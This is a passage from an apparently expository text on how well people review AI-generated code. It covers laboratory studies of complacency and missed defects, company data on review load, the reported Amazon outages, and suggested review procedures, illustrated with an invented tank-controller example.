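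Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested part of this idea in 1993. Volunteers at a simplified flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with most faults. The volunteers had to step in whenever the system missed one. For some, the system caught the same share of faults throughout, and for others its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. Volunteers whose system had constant reliability noticed far fewer of the faults it missed.

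Researchers call this *complacency*, reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been right. It seems to depend on having other work to do, as most code reviewers do. When the volunteers in a second experiment only had to watch the gauges, the difference between constant and variable reliability disappeared.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) compared students who flew simulated missions with and without an automated aid. Students with the aid more often missed events that it failed to announce, which the researchers called errors of omission. They also made errors of commission, following a wrong instruction from the aid even though accurate instruments contradicted it. A code reviewer would make an error of omission by overlooking a defect because no check flagged it, and an error of commission by changing correct code because an AI reviewer wrongly criticised it.

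People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling luggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Some of those misses came from hasty key presses, and Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that people who could correct their last answer missed far fewer. Later experiments with simulated luggage still found that people missed more targets when they were rare.

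All of this research applies to code review only by analogy. Simulator gauges change by the second, while a pull request doesn't change while the reviewer reads it, however long that takes. People can recognise a tool in a picture on sight, but a reviewer often has to work out what the code should do before they can spot a fault. The older experiments therefore suggest possible causes to look for, but their miss rates are a poor guide to how often reviewers miss faults in code.

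### An experiment with silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recreated a situation close to the tank reviewer's. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, several of whom described complacency. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they checked less when a task mattered little or they were in a hurry.

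The researchers then gave 36 people six small Python tasks each, in two rounds of three. The participants were 19 to 35 years old, and most rated their Python as intermediate. In each task, the participant had a coding agent write one function. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task and had a silent defect that passed the provided checks in another. In the remaining task, the code had an obvious defect that made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. The order varied between participants.

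Participants had to get the checks to pass before submitting their work, and were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs or question the agent, so they had the means to find the silent defects.

Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (39%); a 72nd task had no usable result. The rate varied widely between tasks. Nine of 12 people fixed a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged classes when one began exactly as another ended. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

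After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unresolved defect (79%), they answered 4 or 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when the defect had been resolved, so a team could not use a reviewer's confidence to decide which approvals needed a second review.

Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more informative. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point more thorough on the task where they succeeded. The ratings were useful only for comparing one person's tasks with each other, because participants who generally rated themselves as thorough weren't necessarily more thorough than anyone else.

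Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairs, so the difference doesn't prove that five more minutes of reading would have exposed the defects. Successful participants also spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for the rest. They may have been reading or thinking. A manager who judged reviewers by time spent typing would have favoured the less successful ones. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish success from failure.

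### Where the checking stopped

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond running the required checks on the agent's work, such as trying an input or asking the agent a question. The table shows how far they got.

| Furthest point reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not one that the defect affected | 5 |
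| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't resolve it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect after a relevant check | 26 |
| Resolved the defect by inspecting and editing the code | 2 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested a specific requirement. Many asked the agent to "check" its own code or to write more tests, and were reassured by the answer. One participant said they assumed the solution was correct once the test cases and the required checks had passed.

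To find the defect in the billing task, the participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund, then notice that the balance wasn't zero. Rerunning the supplied example revealed nothing about refunds, and neither did a sensible test of cancelled charges. The equivalent test for the tank would be to make only sensor A fail and see whether the valve closed. Even then, a reviewer who had just read the generated specification might see the open valve and conclude that the controller was working. The five participants who produced evidence of a defect without recognising it made this kind of mistake.

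After seeing the results of their first three tasks, participants resolved 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They made extra checks about as often as before but recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. Their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since nobody repeated the first round without seeing their results.

Programming skill seems to have mattered too. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so someone who delegates to an agent every day may be no better at catching its mistakes than someone who rarely does.

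### The effect of a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues expected participants to look harder at the agent's next output after a failed check, which ought to remind them that the agent can be wrong. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious one, but 1 of 11 when the agent completed a task correctly in between. A single success seems to have been enough to restore their trust.

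That result would be worrying for a pipeline in which nine in ten changes are sound, but it rests on very little data. Only six people were in the group with a correct task in between, and the tasks differed in difficulty. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.046), though it held after adjusting for difficulty. Across all tasks, participants resolved 39% of silent defects before they had seen an obvious failure and 40% afterwards. The fading effect fits older research on complacency, but a larger experiment could easily contradict it.

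The experiment may understate or overstate how well reviewers perform. One participant said the tasks seemed unimportant and that he or she would check more if the stakes were high. But two-thirds of the agent's first attempts were faulty, and participants learned after three tasks that they might have missed something. If rare defects are as hard to find in code as in pictures of luggage, reviewers who meet one defect in ten changes could do worse than these participants did.

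### Judging generated assertions

Reviews might be shorter if people read something briefer than the code, such as a generated assertion about the program's result. This works only if people can recognise a wrong assertion.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, to judge ten assertions each. Each assertion came with a short function that the participants could assume was correct, and half of the assertions were wrong. The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the wrong ones, which is about the rate expected from random guessing.

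The hardest example involved a function that returns the items two lists have in common, without repeats. The wrong assertion required the result to keep the repeats from the first list. It looked plausible and held for lists with no repeats. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it recognised it as wrong, while 92% accepted the correct version.

Programmers took less time to accept a wrong assertion (97 seconds on average) than to catch one (123 seconds). Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, much as in the experiment with silent defects. More experienced programmers did better in that experiment, but not in this one.

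Plain-language comments describing some of the assertions brought no significant improvement either, even when they were exact. Vague comments, which left out one of the assertion's conditions, led to worse results than exact ones. They also raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment. A coding agent normally describes its changes, and this result suggests that a vague description could do more harm than none. However, the study didn't formally test the difference in accuracy between vague comments and no comments (54% against 63%).

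Kaufman and Murali then listened to ten people think aloud as they judged 50 assertions. The participants were wrong 11 times, and seven of those answers involved intuition, a sense that the assertion seemed right or wrong. They did better when they could match the parts of an assertion one by one with the function's description. When they suspected an error, they usually confirmed it by working through an input that would break the assertion. They seldom looked for such an input when the assertion seemed correct, which may be why they missed the plausible errors.

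Neither experiment proves that people trusted the output because a machine wrote it, since neither had a group judging human-written work, and people miss defects in that too. Kaufman and Murali suggest that programmers may have a bias towards accepting AI output, but also that showing a statement to be wrong may take more thought than confirming a correct one. A reviewer can confirm the tank's rule with any case where it works, but has to think of the case where a single sensor fails to refute it.

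### The effort of checking

Careful review is tiring, and an AI assistant can add to the work. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI assistance increased the workload of programmers trying to understand code, at every program size and level of experience. They still had to understand the code and also had to compare the assistant's output with their own understanding.

In an experiment for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Guangrui Fan, Dandan Liu, Lihu Pan and Rui Zhang measured a hidden burden of verification and connected it to stress and fatigue, according to *When Help Hurts*, CHI 2026 map's review of their paper. According to the review, they also separated out the effects of the interface, so a team might be able to reduce the burden by changing how its tools present their output.

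The cost formula used earlier assumes that a reviewer has the same chance of finding a defect per minute on the last change of the week as on the first. If reviewers tire, they will find fewer defects in the recommended 12 minutes on Friday afternoon, and longer reviews would tire them further.

Conscientious reviewers may tire soonest because they put the most effort into checking. One practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said, "I need to look through the result line by line, I'm accountable for it". Another reviewer could avoid that effort by approving at a glance, and the two approvals would look the same to everyone else.

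Large changes and time pressure can weaken review regardless of how much reviewers trust AI. Kamalı and colleagues summarise earlier research in which large changes made reviewers less able to detect defects and their comments less useful. Under time pressure, reviewers inspected changes hastily, approved them with little more than "looks good to me" or left them unreviewed. AI generators tend to worsen both problems because they make it easy to produce more and larger changes.

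### Review under a mandate to double output

Laboratory studies can't show what happens when reviewers face a growing queue for months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use.

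The company reached its target after ten months. By then, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written. The table shows how review changed over the period, though most rows contain approximate figures.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
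| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that people approved without comment | 50% | 50% |

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

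Multiplying the percentages by the growth in volume suggests that people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, so the company's reviewers were doing more work. But it also suggests that about nine times as many pull requests had no human review.

It is unclear from the records alone whether an approval without comment followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong. But reviewers had twice as many pull requests, most of them larger than before, so they probably read each one less closely. Pull requests that did receive written comments also took longer as volume rose. The slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from the first edit to the end of review before the rise, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026.

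Reviewers at this company don't appear to have approved AI code with little scrutiny because they trusted it more than human code. Pull requests with the AI label were just as likely as others to receive a human review when author, month and size of change were the same. They also attracted about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. He and colleagues warn that the label may reflect differences in complexity that they couldn't measure. Human review seems to have declined because there was too much to read, and partly because the company deliberately sent some changes through AI review and automatic approval instead.

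This is one company, and its many new projects and generous tool budget favour AI adoption. A company with older code might see less growth in output and less pressure on its reviewers.

Reviewers at Meta are under similar pressure. Adams and colleagues report that, in a year, the number of lines in a typical change submitted by a person grew by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer grew by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. If the two increases apply to the same work, each developer now produces about three times as much code for others to review. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though they don't say by how much, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Meta responded with RADAR, a scheme that automatically approves some low-risk changes.

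### The case for checking less

People who check less may be making a sensible decision. Under the cost formula, a reviewer should spend less time on each change when the generator makes fewer mistakes. The 12 interviewees in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues often described this reasoning. They checked work that mattered, let the rest through, and valued the time they saved.

AI review may also make up for some of the lost human attention. The benchmark by Yang and colleagues showed that the best AI reviewers find many bugs that people miss. At Meta, experts examined every production incident that followed an automated RADAR approval and concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught the problem in any of them. Knowing what had gone wrong may have influenced their judgement. But if they were right, human review of those changes would have wasted people's time.

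However, the laboratory results are hard to reconcile with a deliberate choice to skip checks, because someone who knowingly skips a check should be less sure of the result. The participants who missed silent defects were mostly confident that their solutions met all the requirements, and the programmers who accepted wrong assertions were as confident as those who caught them. The people who missed these errors seem to have believed that they had checked enough.

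Reducing checks sensibly also requires some idea of the defect rate. Meta scores the risk of each change and watches for incidents, so its automatic approvals are at least based on measurements. The company that doubled its output appears to have cut human review because the queue was growing, and He and colleagues describe the company as routing work around people to keep pace. Fewer reviews might have been right there too, but a full queue is evidence of a shortage of reviewers, not of whether the code needs reviewing.

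Both explanations may be true, but of different people. An engineer who only glances at a new column in the tank's weekly report is saving time sensibly. If the same engineer only glances at the valve rule because the last 50 changes were fine, that is complacency. The approval records would look identical in both cases.

### What flat revert rates can show

The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one, usually because something went wrong) fell slightly. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, but pull requests per developer rose faster, to 1.8 times. If reviewers had begun to let many more serious faults through, the share of reverts should have risen.

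He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair their AI-written code soon after merging it. Within seven days, the author of an AI-labelled pull request was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which defects in the earlier code wouldn't explain. The researchers tested the difference between the two effects directly and estimated it at 0.3 points, which was far from statistically significant. AI users seem to have been busier in general, with no sign of extra repair work. The test is coarse because the researchers couldn't see whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change.

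These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because somebody would have reverted the added code if it had broken the company's product every week. Smaller changes in the quality of review could easily go unnoticed.

Suppose that 10% of the tank team's changes are defective and reviewers catch 80% of those, so 2% of all changes have an escaped defect. The team then adopts a generator with half the defect rate, but its reviewers relax and catch only 60% of the defects. Escaped defects still affect 2% of changes, so the revert rate will probably stay flat. If the reviewers had stayed as careful as before, the figure would have fallen to 1%, but the team can't see this missed improvement in its revert rate.

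Reverts also depend on somebody noticing the fault. The tanks in the invented example could run for years before the first overflow, and until then nobody would have a reason to revert the valve rule. Adams and colleagues caution that engineers may also fix a fault without reverting the change or recording an incident, and may revert a sound change as a precaution.

Some problems are too small to make engineers revert code. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) found that engineers reverted AI-written code less often than human-written code, even though the AI code failed more builds before release and its resource use grew faster. By early 2026, the memory use of functions with a lot of AI code had grown to 1.36 times its starting level, compared with 1.25 times for human-written functions. Hardly anyone would undo a working change over a few per cent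 of extra memory, but a company that runs thousands of such functions has to pay for that memory.

### Rejecting sound output

Reviewers also reject correct output. The programmers in the study by Kaufman and Murali misjudged about 26% of the correct assertions. The usual pattern reversed for a function called match_parens, where only 18% of those who saw the correct assertion accepted it, while 82% of those who saw the wrong one rejected it. The success with the wrong assertion may owe more to general suspicion than to understanding.

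If the invented tank team's reviewers were as accurate as these programmers, they would catch about 10 of the week's 20 defective changes and reject about 47 of the 180 sound ones. Each mistaken rejection takes time and can introduce a defect. For example, a reviewer might reject a correct rule that closes the valve when either sensor fails, perhaps because having two sensors seemed to make that unnecessary. A coding agent might then change "either" to "both".

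Telling reviewers to be more suspicious would make them accept fewer faulty items but reject more correct ones. The standard model of signal detection assumes that a reviewer forms an impression of how wrong each item looks and rejects anything beyond a certain point. Applied to the assertion results, it suggests that programmers with the same ability would have to reject about 59% of correct assertions to catch 80% of the wrong ones. For the tank team, that would mean rejecting more than 100 sound changes a week. This is a rough estimate from pooled answers, but it shows why a warning can't replace better evidence. A reviewer who has the owner's request at hand can tell right from wrong more easily, and so can reduce both kinds of error.

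### Loss of reviewing skill

Bainbridge's argument about unpractised skills has a parallel in software. Engineers learn what faults look like partly by writing code and finding their own mistakes. If an AI model writes nearly everything, they get less of that practice, but they still have to judge the result. One interviewee in Dissanayake and colleagues' study worried that "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI".

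Relying on AI could plausibly erode reviewers' skill, but there is little evidence of this in code review. Better programmers resolved more silent defects, which suggests that a loss of skill would let more faults through. But that comparison was between different people at a single time, so it doesn't show that anyone's skill declined. Experience didn't help at all with the assertions, so reviewers of short logical statements may need something other than general programming practice. He and colleagues cite a warning that long reliance on AI can erode the ability to evaluate and debug code, but the warning comes from a conceptual framework, not a measurement.

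A company's records won't show whether its reviewers have become worse at finding defects. He et al. had 28 months of data on who reviewed what, how quickly and with how many comments, but nothing on how many of the defects in those changes the reviewers found. Reviewers would write fewer comments and approve more changes if they had become worse at finding defects, but also if their colleagues had started using a better generator.

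## Organising human review

In the laboratory, most people who missed silent defects never tested the requirement that the code violated. Trying harder might not have helped them, because many were checking the wrong things. A team can change what reviewers check by changing the order in which they see the material. The team also has to give reviewers enough time, which may mean limiting how much the pipeline produces.

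### A procedure for one review

1. Read the original need, such as the owner's ticket, before anything the generator wrote.
2. Write down what could go wrong if the artefact doesn't meet that need, and pick the most serious item.
3. Produce one piece of evidence that would expose that problem, writing down the expected result before looking at the actual one.
4. Only then read the generator's explanation, specification and tests, and compare them with the evidence.

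The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues supports the middle two steps. Participants tested a risk specific to the task in 40 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, and they resolved the defect in 26 of those 40 (65%). They resolved it in only two of the other 31. Participants chose their own checks, so skill may explain part of the gap. Better programmers may have been more likely both to choose a relevant test and to fix the defect it revealed. Writing down the expected result should help reviewers like the five participants who produced evidence of a defect but didn't recognise it.

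In a review of an invented tank controller, the reviewer starts with ticket 12, in which the owner asks for the valve to close if either sensor fails. The reviewer lists three possible problems. The valve could stay open when only one sensor has failed, it could close too late as the level rises, or the controller could trust a stuck sensor. The first could cause an overflow and takes a minute to test, so the reviewer tests it first. On the test rig, the reviewer sets the level to 50%, writes "closed" as the expected result and disconnects sensor A, but the valve stays open.

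The reviewer now opens the generated specification, finds the word "both", and sees that the third test requires an open valve. Someone who had read the specification first might have watched the valve stay open and thought the controller was working. Because this reviewer had already written "closed", the passing test looks like a second error. The reviewer checks their reading of the ticket with the owner, then returns the change with the test result attached.

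Each test covers one risk, so the stuck sensor needs its own test. Even if the valve had closed, the reviewer would still have had to read the change.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

The generator's explanation comes last because people who see an AI system's answer first tend to adopt it. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested three *cognitive forcing functions*, which are steps that make people think before they can accept an answer. In their study, 199 people used a simulated AI to choose lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals. People either made a decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, had to wait for it, or saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but Jarmak points out that they didn't eliminate it.

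Later work suggests that the wording of the question matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI model produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Combining the two questions seemed ineffective or even harmful. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so reviewers given the choice might pick the less effective one.

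For the tank, a reviewer could ask what the specification assumes when one sensor fails. It assumes the other sensor is reliable, which the owner never said. What-if questions may still be more useful in code review than in writing, because a reviewer can answer them by running the controller.

Reviewers can also satisfy a forcing function without thinking. Jarmak warns that experienced reviewers may learn to enter meaningless text. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), an experiment with experienced code reviewers, some participants left no comments even on code with seeded bugs. The researchers then made at least one comment compulsory, but a compulsory comment doesn't show that the reviewer examined the code. A recorded test result is harder to fake, and the next reviewer can repeat the test.

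### Explanations and labels

Explanations did not reduce over-reliance in the experiment with meals. Ghosh and colleagues cite other work in which explanations increased it by raising people's confidence in the AI system. In an experiment by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), participants solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance in hard mazes because they made checking the advice much easier than solving the maze. They made little difference in easy mazes, where people could already check the advice without much effort.

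A generator's notes make checking easier when they describe specific behaviour that a reviewer can test, such as "the valve stays open at 50% with sensor A disconnected". A reviewer can confirm this on the rig in a minute, and it would alarm anyone who had read the ticket. A general assurance that "the controller handles sensor failures safely" doesn't make checking any easier.

Labelling code as AI-written seems a weak countermeasure. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eyes as they read four Python files averaging 77 lines. Some passages had a label naming a fictional AI tool, although people had written all the code before October 2021. Reviewers spent more time on labelled code but didn't scrutinise it more closely. In the experiment with seeded bugs, disclosing AI use didn't bias the reviews, but the supposed author's seniority did. Hiding the author's name until the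 reviewer has recorded a first opinion might therefore help more than an AI label.

### Smaller changes and checklists

Splitting a large change into smaller ones may not help reviewers find more defects, even though they find fewer in large changes. Marco di Biase and colleagues (2019) tested this with 28 developers, comparing large changes with the same edits split into coherent parts. Splitting reduced the number of wrongly reported issues but didn't increase the number of defects found.

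Splitting also lets the tank team review the valve rule separately and at length. If the edit to that rule were part of a 400-line change to the weekly report, the whole change might get the short review that suits a report.

Checklists date back to the formal inspections of the 1970s. Kamalı and colleagues recount that an artefact couldn't pass inspection until someone had verified all the corrections against the checklists. A more recent experiment suggests that telling reviewers which risk to look for may matter more than giving them a checklist. Larissa Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review code online. Those told to focus on security were about eight times as likely to find a security fault. Also giving them a security checklist didn't significantly improve their results further, even when it was tailored to the faults in the code.

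For the tank, the person requesting the review could write "check what happens when one sensor fails" at the top. This directs reviewers only to risks that somebody has already thought of, so they should still make their own list of risks.

### A second reviewer

Evidence from aviation gives little support for adding a second person as a safeguard. Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone in simulated flights. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automated aid failed to announce, and just as likely to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing the events the aid had missed.

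The members of each crew worked together, so each may have relied on the other as well as on the aid. Older software research supports working separately. Kamalı and colleagues describe a study by Votta in which people found most defects while preparing alone for an inspection meeting. Johnson and Tjahjono found no significant difference in defect detection between inspections with and without a meeting. Two reviewers should therefore each read the request and test a risk before they compare findings.

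If two reviewers each find 80% of the defects and their misses are independent, together they find 96%. But if they read the tank's generated specification without reading the ticket, each will probably accept the word "both". The most useful second reviewer for the valve rule might be a plant operator who works from the ticket and doesn't read the code.

Some changes don't have even one independent reviewer. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests in public GitHub projects were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Researchers can count that developer as an independent reviewer, because the agent wrote the code, or as an author checking their own work. This choice determines whether agent-written changes appear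 to get more or less independent review than human-written ones. For the tank, it is safer to count the developer as an author, because a developer who misread the ticket would pass the mistake on to the agent and then miss it in review.

### Requirements without a test

A review tool could list the owner's requirements and show which ones have no test. Such a list might have helped participants in the experiment on silent defects, although nobody tried it there. The table shows an example for the tank.

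| Owner's requirement | Generated test | What the test expects |
|---|---|---|
| Valve closes at 90% | Raises the level to 90% | Valve closes |
| Valve closes if only sensor A fails | Fails only sensor A | Valve stays open |
| Valve closes if only sensor B fails | None | |

A tool that showed only the first two columns would mark sensor A as tested and sensor B as untested. A reviewer who then tested sensor B by making it fail would find the defect, but one who trusted the existing test for sensor A would miss the defect there. The expected result therefore needs to appear next to the owner's words.

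### Reviewer capacity

All these countermeasures take time. Suppose the invented team's reviewers have 60 hours a week between them. Spending 20 minutes on each of the 200 changes would take 67 hours, so about 20 would go unreviewed each week. After ten weeks, the backlog would equal a full week's output.

Sorting changes by risk keeps the review work within capacity. If reviewers spend 45 minutes on each of 40 high-risk changes and eight minutes on each of the other 160, the total is 51 hours, or 86% of capacity. However, the lower-risk changes get a weaker review. Under the detection formula used earlier, a reviewer finds about 80% of defects in eight minutes and 98% in 20. If 16 of those 160 changes are defective, about three defects escape each week, compared with fewer than one if each review took 20 minutes.

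It may seem wasteful to leave nine hours unused, but the spare time keeps delays short. A simple queue formula shows why:

average wait = average review time × load/(1 − load)

Load is the share of available hours spent on reviews. The formula treats the reviewers as one person working 60 hours a week, and assumes that changes arrive at random and that review times vary. With the mix of long and short reviews above, the average review takes 15.4 minutes.

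| Changes a week | Load | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 117 | 50% | 15 minutes |
| 164 | 70% | 36 minutes |
| 200 | 86% | 1.5 hours |
| 222 | 95% | 5 hours |
| 229 | 98% | 12 hours |
| 234 or more | Over 100% | Keeps growing |

Going from 200 to 222 changes adds 11% to the output but makes the wait about three times as long. When several changes arrive together, reviewers fall behind and can catch up only in their spare time. Raising the load from 86% to 95% cuts that spare time from 14% of their hours to 5%, so each backlog lasts much longer and the next group of changes often arrives before reviewers have cleared it. Real waits could be longer than those in the table if agents submit dozens of changes overnight.

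The team can reduce the load by adding reviewers, shortening reviews or generating fewer changes. New reviewers take time to learn the plant, and shorter reviews let more defects through. An unreviewed change is no use to the owner, so generating more changes than the team can review adds no benefit. A limit of 164 changes a week would cut the average wait to 36 minutes. A limit of 154 would instead allow 20 minutes to review each change while keeping the load at its present 86%.

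The pipeline could limit the review queue by pausing whenever ten changes are waiting. During a pause, the agent could link each statement in the waiting specifications to its source. Jarmak argues that a capacity plan based on the number of generated changes ignores review, which is the scarce resource. He warns against adding a forcing function while keeping an impossible deadline, because reviewers may have less time to think about the most serious cases.

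### Which AI-written changes get reviewed

Many reviewers decide whether a change merits their attention before they start reviewing it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 239 practitioners from 31 countries answered questions about AI-written pull requests. Of these, 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Two-thirds required an AI-written change to pass its automated checks before review, 57% wanted a clear description, and 42% looked for evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19% used the same criteria for human and AI work when deciding whether to start a review.

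The most common reason for postponing or skipping a review, chosen by 65% of respondents, was a vague or generic AI-written description. About half put off reviewing very large changes without a clear breakdown, and the same share put off reviewing changes in behaviour without tests.

These rules save reviewers' time, but they don't pick out the most dangerous changes. The tank's valve rule would satisfy nearly all of them, since it is a small change with a clear description, a known owner and three passing tests. Some of the respondents' proposals would work better. A third of the 171 who suggested a team rule wanted evidence matched to the risk, such as a rollback plan for a database change. Others wanted to send changes involving permissions or secrets to an expert in that area. The tank team could require any change to the valve rule to include a recorded result showing what happens when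 each sensor fails.

Respondents also had strong views about how work should be divided between submitters and reviewers. One wrote that the exchange is unfair and unsustainable "if it saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Of the 128 usable answers, 43% described strain or frustration at doing work that the submitter should have done, such as debugging and validation. The paper calls this work "reviewability debt". More than half said they would put more effort into a review when the contributor had visibly made an effort too.

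Open-source projects face the same problem with newcomers. Of the respondents, 56% would ask a newcomer suspected of submitting unexamined AI work to show that they understood it, and only 17% would give such work no special handling. The paper also cites a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. About three-quarters of those policies required human involvement. Such rules protect maintainers, but they can also deter newcomers who would have become good contributors.

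The survey relies on self-reports, and actual behaviour may be changing quickly. Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025 more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. At the company that told its engineers to double their output, human review became less common over a similar period. The trends may differ because the company had a target to meet and paid for the reviewers' time, whereas an open-source maintainer can often leave a change waiting. Neither study tested this explanation.

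### The Amazon outages of March 2026

A reported rule at Amazon shows how hard it can be to establish what a company requires of its reviewers. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that stopped customers from checking out. The Financial Times reported that an internal briefing linked a "trend of incidents" partly to "Gen-AI assisted changes".

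The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relays a Financial Times report that Amazon's junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off all AI-assisted changes. Roytburg adds that the newspaper saw two versions of a document for a meeting about the outages, and that only the earlier one named AI-assisted changes as a factor.

Amazon disputes much of this. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said its own systems had let that error have a broader impact than it should have. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon specifically denied requiring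 senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

Another report, from NDTV citing Business Insider, may partly reconcile the two accounts. It describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical systems, during which two people had to review each change and engineers had to use a documented approval process. If those rules applied to all changes, whether written by people or AI, Amazon could truthfully deny having a special rule for AI. The public accounts rely on internal documents that outsiders can't examine, so it remains unclear whether the senior sign-off rule ever existed.

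Even if it did, it might have missed the causes of these outages. According to NDTV, the largest outage followed a change that someone deployed without formal approval. Requiring another signature wouldn't prevent that unless the deployment system refused unsigned changes. A rule limited to AI-written code wouldn't have applied to the incident involving bad advice. The distinction between AI-written code and AI advice matters when designing a review, although the newsletter Last Week in AWS mocked Amazon for drawing it. A reviewer who didn't also check whether the wiki was up to date might have found nothing wrong with the engineer's work.

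Senior sign-off would also concentrate the work on a few people. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) involved developers in designing ways to review AI-written changes. Their most common answer was that AI had written between 31% and 60% of the code they reviewed, so a rule covering all AI-written code would apply to a large part of a team's output. If the invented tank team had one senior engineer with 20 hours a week for sign-offs, and 150 changes a week needed sign-off, each would get eight minutes.

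### Responsibility for a signature

A signature identifies somebody to blame after a failure, whether or not that person could have prevented it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

If the tank's reviewer had the owner's ticket, a test rig and 45 minutes, but skimmed the specification and signed it, it seems fair to hold that reviewer responsible. A reviewer with eight minutes, the generated specification and no ticket couldn't have discovered that "both" was wrong, and disciplining them would leave the next reviewer in the same position. In that case, the main responsibility belongs to whoever set the workload and decided what reviewers would see.

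A serious objection to excusing the second reviewer is that if "I couldn't have understood it" is always a good enough defence, people can sign anything and signatures lose their value. But a reviewer who doesn't understand a change can refuse to sign, or record what they didn't check. The excuse is much weaker for someone who signed without recording this. Its strength also depends on the employer, because a manager who ranks reviewers by the number of changes they approve is punishing refusals.

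A more specific signature would make responsibility clearer. Instead of "approved", the tank's reviewer could write "I compared the valve rule with ticket 12 and tested it with each sensor disconnected. I did not check the alarm messages." The release manager could then either have someone check the alarms or accept the risk, and would be responsible for that decision. The person who asked the agent for the change should also sign to confirm that they understand it and will maintain it, as many of the survey's respondents already expect.

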